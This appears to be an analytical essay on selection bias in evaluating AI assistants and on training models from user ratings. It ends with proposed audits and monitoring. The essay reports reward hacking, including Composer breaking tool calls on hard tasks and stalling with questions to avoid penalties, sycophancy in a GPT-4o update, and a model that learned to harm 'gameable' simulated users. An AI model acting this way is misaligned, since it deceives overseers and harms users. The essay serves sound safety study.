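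TFD then assigned values to the missing work, assuming that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It also assumed that the speed-up on the missing tasks was higher by the difference between those two groups, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the largest estimated speed-up, 25%. Averaging the observed and assigned values gave 20%.

TFD says this adjustment can't correct for selection and isn't a best guess. The assumption that half of the tasks were missing is also more extreme than METR's survey supports. But 20% isn't an upper limit, because the missing tasks could be unlike anything in the data. If one task in ten had taken two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, and the rest had a 6% saving, that alone would raise the average saving per task to about 14%.

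The first study had this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The measured slowdown of 19% may therefore apply only to tasks that developers were willing to do with or without AI.

METR has since tried a design that gives participants no reason to refuse. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) gave everyone the same job, speeding up a model-training script, so nobody could hold back a task. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Each participant was allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. However, the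 result compares two AI models on one task and doesn't measure how much either improves on working without AI.

### Two hours or nineteen

Users' choice of tasks probably also explains part of a large gap in Anthropic's data. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It estimated how long a task must take a person before Claude's success rate falls to 50%. For Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 2 hours on METR's fixed set of tasks. In Anthropic's usage data, it was about 3.5 hours on the programming interface (the API), which mostly serves businesses, and around 19 hours on Claude.ai, the consumer product.

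Anthropic offers two explanations. Users bring tasks that they are fairly confident will work, which is selection. They can also break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, which is a real advantage of working together and not a bias. Measuring the two separately would take four figures, and only two are available:

| | Claude works alone | User corrects Claude step by step |
|---|---|---|
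| Fixed tasks | about 2 hours (METR) | not measured |
| Tasks that users chose | not measured | about 19 hours (Claude.ai) |

The API figure does not clearly fill the lower left cell, even though each API record is a single request and reply. If it did, selection would account for the rise from 2 to 3.5 hours, and correction for the rest. According to Anthropic's full report, however, some of those records come from the middle of longer exchanges, so a user may already have broken the task into steps. The API and Claude.ai also attract different work. Computing and mathematical tasks make up 52% of API use and 36% of Claude.ai use, and the average API task would take a person 1.7 hours, compared with 3.1 hours on Claude.ai.

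The choices are also connected, because someone who plans to supervise Claude closely can risk bringing a harder task. So even with all four figures, there might be no single correct way to divide the gap.

Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Claude judged from the transcripts whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and Anthropic warns against treating these estimates as exact. The 2, 3.5 and 19 hours also measure different things. Anthropic's two figures come from straight lines fitted to averages for categories of work, so the 19 hours doesn't mean that Claude completed half of the individual tasks of that length.

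Because those lines are nearly flat, a small error in the success rate greatly changes the task length at which they reach 50%. The Decoder reports that success on the API fell from roughly 60% for tasks under an hour to about 45% for those over five hours, a drop of around 3 points per hour. If Claude overestimated its own success rate by 5 points, the API figure would fall from 3.5 hours to about 2, the same as METR's. On Claude.ai, the average success rate was 67% and the average task length was 3.1 hours. A line from that point to 50% at 19 hours falls only about 1 point per hour, so the same error would change the 19-hour figure by around five hours.

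A company could fill the empty cells with an experiment that asks users to work through METR's tasks with Claude and runs Claude alone on a sample of the tasks users had brought. The 19-hour figure describes what users and Claude achieved together on work the users chose. Until someone runs that experiment, it would be a mistake to expect the same from Claude on work a manager assigns.

### When dissatisfied users leave

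Users also select themselves by leaving. Suppose a product has 1,000 users, of whom 700 are satisfied and 300 are not. Nobody new joins, nobody's opinion changes, and half of the dissatisfied users leave each month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 150 | 75 |
| Measured satisfaction | 70% | 82% | 90% |

Even if the company surveyed every current user and they all answered honestly, it would still see satisfaction rise by 20 points even though the product had not improved. If an advertising campaign then brought in 1,000 new users, 70% of them satisfied, the figure would drop to 79%, and the product would seem to have got worse.

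At Google, developers' sentiment was only weakly linked to whether they kept using the coding assistant. But even small differences in departure rates add up over time. If 10% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied users leave each month, measured satisfaction rises from 70% to 82% in a year.

Users leaving complicates a finding in Anthropic's March 2026 report on learning curves. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, using a sample of conversations from one week in February. The summary reports a 10% higher success rate for the longer-standing users, again as judged by Claude. The raw difference was about 5 percentage points. It fell to about 3 points when comparing users only within the same narrow kind of task, and was about 4 after also allowing for the model, the purpose and the country.

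Anthropic's preferred explanation is that people learn to use Claude better with practice. But the people who signed up early may also have been more technical from the start, or those who found Claude unhelpful may have left, so that only the successful ones remain in the older group. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude.

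The statistical controls mostly address the possibility that experienced users bring easier tasks. They can't rule out that less successful users are more likely to leave, because two people who do the same kind of task in the same country may differ in how well Claude works for them. Suppose half of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations and half in 55%, an average of 65%. If users in the weaker half are 13% less likely than the others to stay each month, they will make up only 30% of the group after six months. The average will then be 69%, which produces the 4-point gap even if no one has learned anything.

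Users may still improve with practice, which is a reasonable guess for a tool that takes some skill to use. To find out, a company would have to follow the same people over time. If those who stayed for six months were already succeeding at their current rate in their first week, departures or differences between cohorts explain the gap. If they started at the same level as everyone else and then improved, either they learned or the model got better, and comparing them with newcomers on the same model would help to separate the two.

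Tracking a cohort, meaning everyone who joined in a given month, also gives a more accurate measure of satisfaction, because the company keeps leavers in the denominator and reports them as a separate group. In month 3 of the example, 70% of the original users are satisfied, 7.5% are dissatisfied and 22.5% have left. Some leavers may have been satisfied customers who finished a project or changed jobs. The satisfaction rate is therefore between 70%, if all the leavers were dissatisfied, and 92.5%, if all were satisfied. Following up a random sample of leavers would narrow that range, though they are probably among the hardest users to reach, and deleted accounts may leave no contact address.

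### Finding out about undelegated work

The most direct way to learn about undelegated tasks is to try the AI on them. A company can list work before anyone decides who will do it, such as the open tickets in a software team's tracker, and run the system on a random sample from that list. The results then show how the system does on tasks that no user would have handed over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, although two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

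A fixed list of tasks lets evaluators compare successive models, but it covers only the work its makers chose and becomes outdated as people's jobs change. The findings also depend on which outcome evaluators measure. In an experiment by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, people with AI scored 25% more points on four set workplace tasks than people without it, but the time they took did not differ significantly. A fixed list also can't easily measure satisfaction, because the participants don't need the results of the tasks.

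Diaries can show how much work is missing from the log. The company asks a random sample of users to record every task they do in a working day and to explain why they did some by hand. In the delegation example, this would reveal the 2,000 hard tasks that users still do themselves. It wouldn't show whether the AI could have done them, so the company would still have to test some. Diaries take effort, and the people willing to keep one may not be typical. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI, only about 2% of the people it had emailed replied. Respondents reported a median speedup of three times, but METR doubts that such answers are accurate.

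Using existing work records avoids some of that effort. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million events from the code repositories, ticket systems and calendars of 718 firms, which record work whether or not AI did it. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but output rose by less. With AI agents, this was because reviewing the code took longer. An analyst who looked only at delegated coding tasks would have missed this. But a ticket marked as closed doesn't show whether the result was good, and many kinds of work never get a ticket.

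Randomised encouragement can reveal how well the AI does on tasks that users are hesitant to delegate. Suppose a company shows a randomly chosen half of its users a message suggesting that they try the assistant on harder work. Each half has 2,000 hard tasks:

| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks delegated | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Successes | 600 | 690 |

The message led users to delegate 200 more tasks, of which 90 succeeded. The success rate on these extra tasks was 45%, well below the 60% on tasks users delegated unprompted. The company doesn't need a record of undelegated tasks to estimate this, because random assignment makes the two halves alike. But the estimate has a margin of error of about 23 percentage points either way. It also assumes that the message didn't change how users handled the tasks they would have delegated anyway, and it leaves out the 800 tasks that users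 didn't delegate even when encouraged.

Assigning tasks to AI or to manual work gives a cleaner comparison if people comply, but METR's experience shows that many won't. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* also says that people are increasingly unwilling to work without AI, and suggests looking for old records of how long work took without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the incentive to hold particular tasks back from the study. But more developers would refuse to take part, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect.

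If a company can't do any of this, it can still describe its results accurately. In the delegation example, it could report that 82.5% of the tasks users chose to delegate this month succeeded, and that success on easy tasks rose from 85% to 90%. It can't conclude from this that the assistant can do 82.5% of its users' work. Claims about time saved need the same care. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends half the day coding with AI, four times as fast as without it, and the other half in meetings. Over the whole day, the speed-up is two and a half times.

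## Training on feedback when the model affects who responds

A company that only measures its assistant can treat the response rates r1 and r0 as properties of its users. Once it trains the assistant on their ratings, those rates can change with every update, because the tone, length and wording of an answer affect whether users rate it. Training favours whatever brings in more thumbs-up or fewer thumbs-down, whether or not the answers are better.

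### How the reward can rise without better work

Suppose each thumbs-up earns a reward of +1, each thumbs-down −1 and silence 0. The average reward per task is

q·r1 − (1 − q)·r0

In the running example, that is 0.8 × 2% − 0.2 × 10% = −0.004. The negative sign does no harm by itself, because training works by comparing answers. What matters is which changes raise the number:

| Version | Satisfied (q) | r1 | r0 | Average reward | Positive share of ratings |
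|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 2% | 10% | −0.004 | 44% |
| More users satisfied | 85% | 2% | 10% | +0.002 | 53% |
| Satisfied users click more often | 80% | 3% | 10% | +0.004 | 55% |
| Dissatisfied users complain half as often | 80% | 2% | 5% | +0.006 | 62% |
| Fewer users satisfied, and half the complaint rate | 75% | 2% | 5% | +0.0025 | 55% |

Halving complaints without satisfying any more users earns as much reward as raising satisfaction from 80% to about 88%. The version in the last row satisfies fewer users than the original, yet it scores higher than the one that satisfies 85%. Comparing the odds of a positive rating between versions doesn't correct for this, because it assumes a constant reporting ratio κ, and here κ has fallen from 5 to 2.5.

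Weighting the ratings by the old response rates doesn't solve the problem either. If each thumbs-up counts for 50 tasks and each thumbs-down for 10, the original version gets an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When complaints halve, the reward rises to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, the same as if satisfaction had risen to 85%. Wang and colleagues' method accounts for users acting on some kinds of answer more than others, but it has the same weakness if it learns those tendencies from an older model's logs.

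An answer can reduce complaints in more than one way. A warm apology may leave a user dissatisfied but less inclined to say so, which lowers r0. A confident claim that all the tests passed may leave the user happy with a broken patch, which raises q without raising task success. An audit that asks users whether they were satisfied would reveal the effect of the apology but not that of the false claim.

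A model can also change who responds by changing who uses it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a simulation in which each user has a political position and tends to choose the model closest to it, with a bonus for staying with the previous choice. Each model then moves towards the average feedback from its own users, while another term pulls it back towards a neutral baseline.

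In a simple case, opinions are spread evenly from −1 to +1, everyone picks the nearer of two models, and nothing pulls the models back. Models that start at −0.1 and +0.1 attract users whose positions average −0.5 and +0.5, and training on their feedback moves the models to those points. Each model now suits its own users better but the whole population worse. A company that surveyed only its current users would see an improvement.

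### Composer's broken tool calls and unwritten code

Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. Researchers have documented many cases in simulated environments, but AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) finds Cursor's account of training its Composer model notable because the hacking happened in a live product.

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a terminal command. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

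Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call on the same task in effect earns 0, so the model gets a higher expected reward by breaking the call whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, and any attempt with some chance of success would have a higher expected reward.

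Discarding such examples also inflates the measured success rate. If a model succeeds on 90% of 700 easy tasks and 20% of 300 hard ones, its true success rate is 69%. If it then breaks its tool calls on every hard task and the company discards those records, the measured success rate will be 90%, even though the true rate has fallen to 63%.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but they don't explain the quirk or the change.

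A zero reward for doing nothing is sometimes appropriate. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the training of Cursor's code-completion model with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the probability that a suggestion is accepted is *a*, its expected reward is 0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25, so the model should show it only when *a* is above 25%. This suits code completion because a developer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. A zero reward is less appropriate when a developer asks for a bug fix and the model responds with an unnecessary question, because the bug is still there.

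The acceptance rate can mislead in the other direction too. GitHub originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate. The company says in *The road to better completions* that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 found that edits stayed in the codebase slightly more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups slightly less often, and latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The shorter wait may have made users less likely to complain, even if the code was no better.

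Putting off risky edits could produce a similar gain in persistence. Suppose 80% of edits normally stay in the codebase, and one in twenty is a risky edit with a 40% chance of staying. If the model asks a question instead of making the risky edits, the share that stays rises to 82%, although developers receive fewer useful edits. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that this explains its results, but the persistence figure would be stronger evidence if Cursor had also reported how many edits each version made and how many requests it completed.

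### Whether real users make gaming harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training offers more opportunities for reward hacking, since the model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores the data. But they argue that hacking is harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where cheating raises the model's score. The company can then treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve its training.

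This argument is plausible for failures that users notice and the company records. A developer whose invoice export still prints the wrong date has good reason to report it. But the argument also assumes, as the team states, that the reward captures what users want. That assumption is false in every case of reward hacking, so the argument can't show that hacking will be discovered.

Cursor's two examples provide little support for the argument. The company found the decline in editing through its own monitoring, and it's unclear from the account how the team discovered the broken tool calls. Users who got a broken call on a hard task were presumably annoyed, but their reactions couldn't be used to correct the model while Cursor was discarding those examples.

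*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a harder case for Cursor's argument. Its experiments used reinforcement learning to train language models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist and was given background notes on each user. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Their notes implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from the notes and behave harmfully towards them, while behaving normally with everyone else.

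In that situation, 98% of users would have nothing to report, and the other 2% would give good ratings. The result shows that this can happen even when most users are unforgiving. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens in deployed products, because the simulation made the two groups easier to tell apart than real people are, and the model was small by current standards.

### Models of thumbs-up at Meta

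Meta has trained chat models on conversations with user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel*, the company's report on 15 versions of these models, describes experiments with "user signal models". Each one predicts from a conversation and a reply whether the user will take a specific action, such as giving a thumbs-up, writing feedback or continuing to chat within ten minutes.

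As with copying, the chance of a thumbs-up depends both on whether the reply satisfies the user and on how readily satisfied users rate that kind of reply. A chat model trained to maximise the prediction can raise either. In a small study at Meta, the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the chat produced similar comparisons between versions to those of the main preference model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices. The user signals therefore seemed to be reasonable measures, but Meta found them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because of four biases:

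- **Delayed feedback.** Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but do react to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favours wordy replies over questions.
- **Ending bias.** Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learns to favour flattery.
- **Inconsistent ratios.** The ratio of positive to negative feedback differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings by recognising the use without judging the reply.
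- **Confounding context.** The models give too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

The way a reward scores missing feedback can lead a model to ask too many clarifying questions or too few. Composer's reward encouraged too many because asking a question avoided a penalty. The delayed-feedback bias would discourage them in a model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings, because users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question.

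The last two biases probably affect reinforcement learning differently, because Meta held the earlier conversation fixed and trained only the final reply. All candidate replies to a prompt share the same use and earlier mood. A score that depends only on those features is the same for good and bad replies, so it adds little useful information to training.

Meta decided to use the signals only to help rank replies for rejection sampling. In this method, the company generates several replies to a prompt, scores them, and trains the chat model on the best one if it scores well enough. This limits the damage a faulty score can do, because the score only selects among replies that existing models write. Reinforcement learning would keep moving the chat model towards whatever scores highly.

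Correcting the reward isn't always enough, because a deployed model also shapes the conversations that become its training data. In one experiment, Meta removed emojis from replies before scoring them, so the reward model couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes this to the chat model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, and Meta now cleans the prompts as well.

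### What caused Meta's V12 failure

Meta measured each release by engagement rather than satisfaction, using week-long A/B tests. Breadth is the average share of periods in which users engaged at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among those who did. These are the results for five versions, with the share of comparisons in which the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's:

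| Version | Preferred on internal conversations | Preferred on user conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V11 | 63.7% | 66.5% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 43.7% | 70.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| V13 | 57.3% | 58.8% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 57.3% | 68.1% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | 50.3% | 55.7% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

In *CharacterFlywheel*, version V12 of the chat model won 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from user conversations but only 43.7% on internal prompts. The paper attributes the gap to overfitting: the reward model had fitted the user conversations it learned from too closely, and training had pushed the chat model towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably.

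The V12 failure is good evidence that a learned reward can stop tracking its target, but not that thumbs data caused this. *CharacterFlywheel* cites V12 as one reason for restricting the thumbs-up models, but its explanation of the failure doesn't mention them. The 70.7% figure comes from a preference model, which learns from annotators' comparisons, and is not an approval rating from users.

*CharacterFlywheel* also mentions excessive emoji use in V12. This is hard to reconcile with its appendix, where emojis appear in 16.7% of V12's replies, compared with 20.2% of V10's.

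After V12, Meta decided to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. That limit would have ruled out V11 and V14, two of the most successful releases. *CharacterFlywheel* says that the versions after V12 stayed within the limit, but V14 reached 68.1%. The gap between the two preference rates is a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, the next largest in the table. But one failure is too few to tell how large a gap should stop a release.

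### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

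The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'* (2025) says the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI says this was "likely amplifying" the shift. It doesn't report results for a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

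It is also unclear whether selection caused the problem. Flattery may have changed response rates by making satisfied users more likely to click or dissatisfied users less likely to complain. It may also have pleased people in the moment, in which case training on honest ratings from every user would still have rewarded it. *Who's in Charge?* warns of a similar incentive, because users in its data gave favourable ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would change the outcome it rewards but would not correct for who gives ratings.

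OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. But the company's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures, so this test shared a weakness with the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision.

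### Safeguards and what each would have caught

The first step is to score every run, including failed and abandoned ones, because later checks depend on complete records. A run that ends in an error should score no better than a failed attempt, unless the model couldn't have caused the error. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor sorts tool errors by cause, separating invalid arguments from timeouts, user cancellations and outages at outside suppliers. A company can safely leave runs that ended in an outage out of training, but not runs that users cancelled, because a user may have cancelled after seeing the model go wrong.

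Scoring every run would have prevented the problem with Composer's broken tool calls. It would have prevented the excessive questions only if Cursor had also judged whether the whole task succeeded, not just the edits. It would not have helped with V12 or GPT-4o, because their rewards favoured the wrong completed answers.

Next, the company should track thumbs-up and thumbs-down for each version as shares of all tasks. In the running example, thumbs-down fall from 2% to 1% of tasks if dissatisfied users complain half as often. They also fall to 1% if the system comes to satisfy 90% of its users, but in that case thumbs-up should rise from 1.6% to 1.8%. Detecting that rise reliably would take about 65,000 tasks per version, and the comparison assumes that r1 hasn't changed.

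The same monitoring should cover actions that affect whether a verdict is possible, such as edits, questions and errors. This is how Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits. The company would probably also have caught the problem with invalid tool calls if it had counted them before discarding them. Heule and Katz write that Cursor now calculates normal error rates for each tool and each model and sends an alert when errors rise well above them. Monitoring response rates would have been less useful for GPT-4o, since an increase in thumbs-up would have looked like success.

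The company also needs an audit sample that it never uses for training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a similar arrangement in simulated training. The researchers trained four small coding models on 1,461 programming problems and rewarded them for passing a deliberately leaky evaluator. A stricter evaluator checked the models' work but never contributed to the reward, so a gap between the two pass rates would indicate cheating. Simulated training can therefore have a check outside the reward, contrary to what Cursor's argument assumes.

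New test cases alone don't make an audit independent. Meta kept its evaluation conversations separate from its training conversations, but reward models of the same kind scored both, and they gave V12 a high score on user conversations. Meta discovered the failure through A/B tests, which measured what users did. An LLM judge is also a weak choice as the only auditor, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges often miss genuine corrections.

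For GPT-4o, the audit would have had to look for sycophancy directly or ask users about the advice some weeks later, because asking them immediately whether they liked the answer might have produced another favourable result. Anthropic has looked for sycophancy directly in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage that Simon Willison quotes, it reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Such topics need extra audit cases. If a model treats only 2% of users badly and each user brings a similar number of tasks, a random audit of 400 tasks will include only about eight from those users.

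An audit can lose its independence if the company uses it to choose which version to release, even if the company never trains on it. Suppose a team audits 20 equally good versions with 400 verdicts each and releases the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be nearly 4 points above the true success rate by chance. A fresh audit of the chosen version would remove this upward bias.

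After each update, the company should use the audit to estimate κ again. In the example where complaints halve, the version receives 160 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Under the old κ of 5, these ratings imply 89% satisfaction. If an audit of 400 tasks finds 80%, the new estimate of κ is 2.5, with a range of about 2 to 3.3 from sampling error. The company would then know that the ratings improved because each dissatisfied user complained less often.

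For GPT-4o, this could have shown whether more users were satisfied or whether dissatisfied users had become less likely to give feedback. It doesn't apply directly to V12, because annotators supplied the preferences, but Meta's reward models also became outdated. One trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch, but only 57.2% in October's, when about half would be right by guessing. Adding the October data to its training raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1%.

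Finally, the company should set a rule in advance for stopping training when the reward and the audit diverge. The rule has to allow for sampling error. If the audit finds 80% satisfaction, give or take 4 points, a reward that implies 82% is consistent with it, but one that implies 89% is not. Such a rule could have stopped V12 before release, because its two preference rates came from offline tests. For GPT-4o, the experts' doubts already conflicted with the A/B results, but OpenAI had no rule that allowed such doubts alone to delay a release. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

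Audits are much slower than the fastest training loops. A company that releases a new version every five hours releases more than 30 in a week, and a weekly audit of 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points. The company can't audit every version properly before users see it, so it should keep the last version that passed an audit ready to restore.
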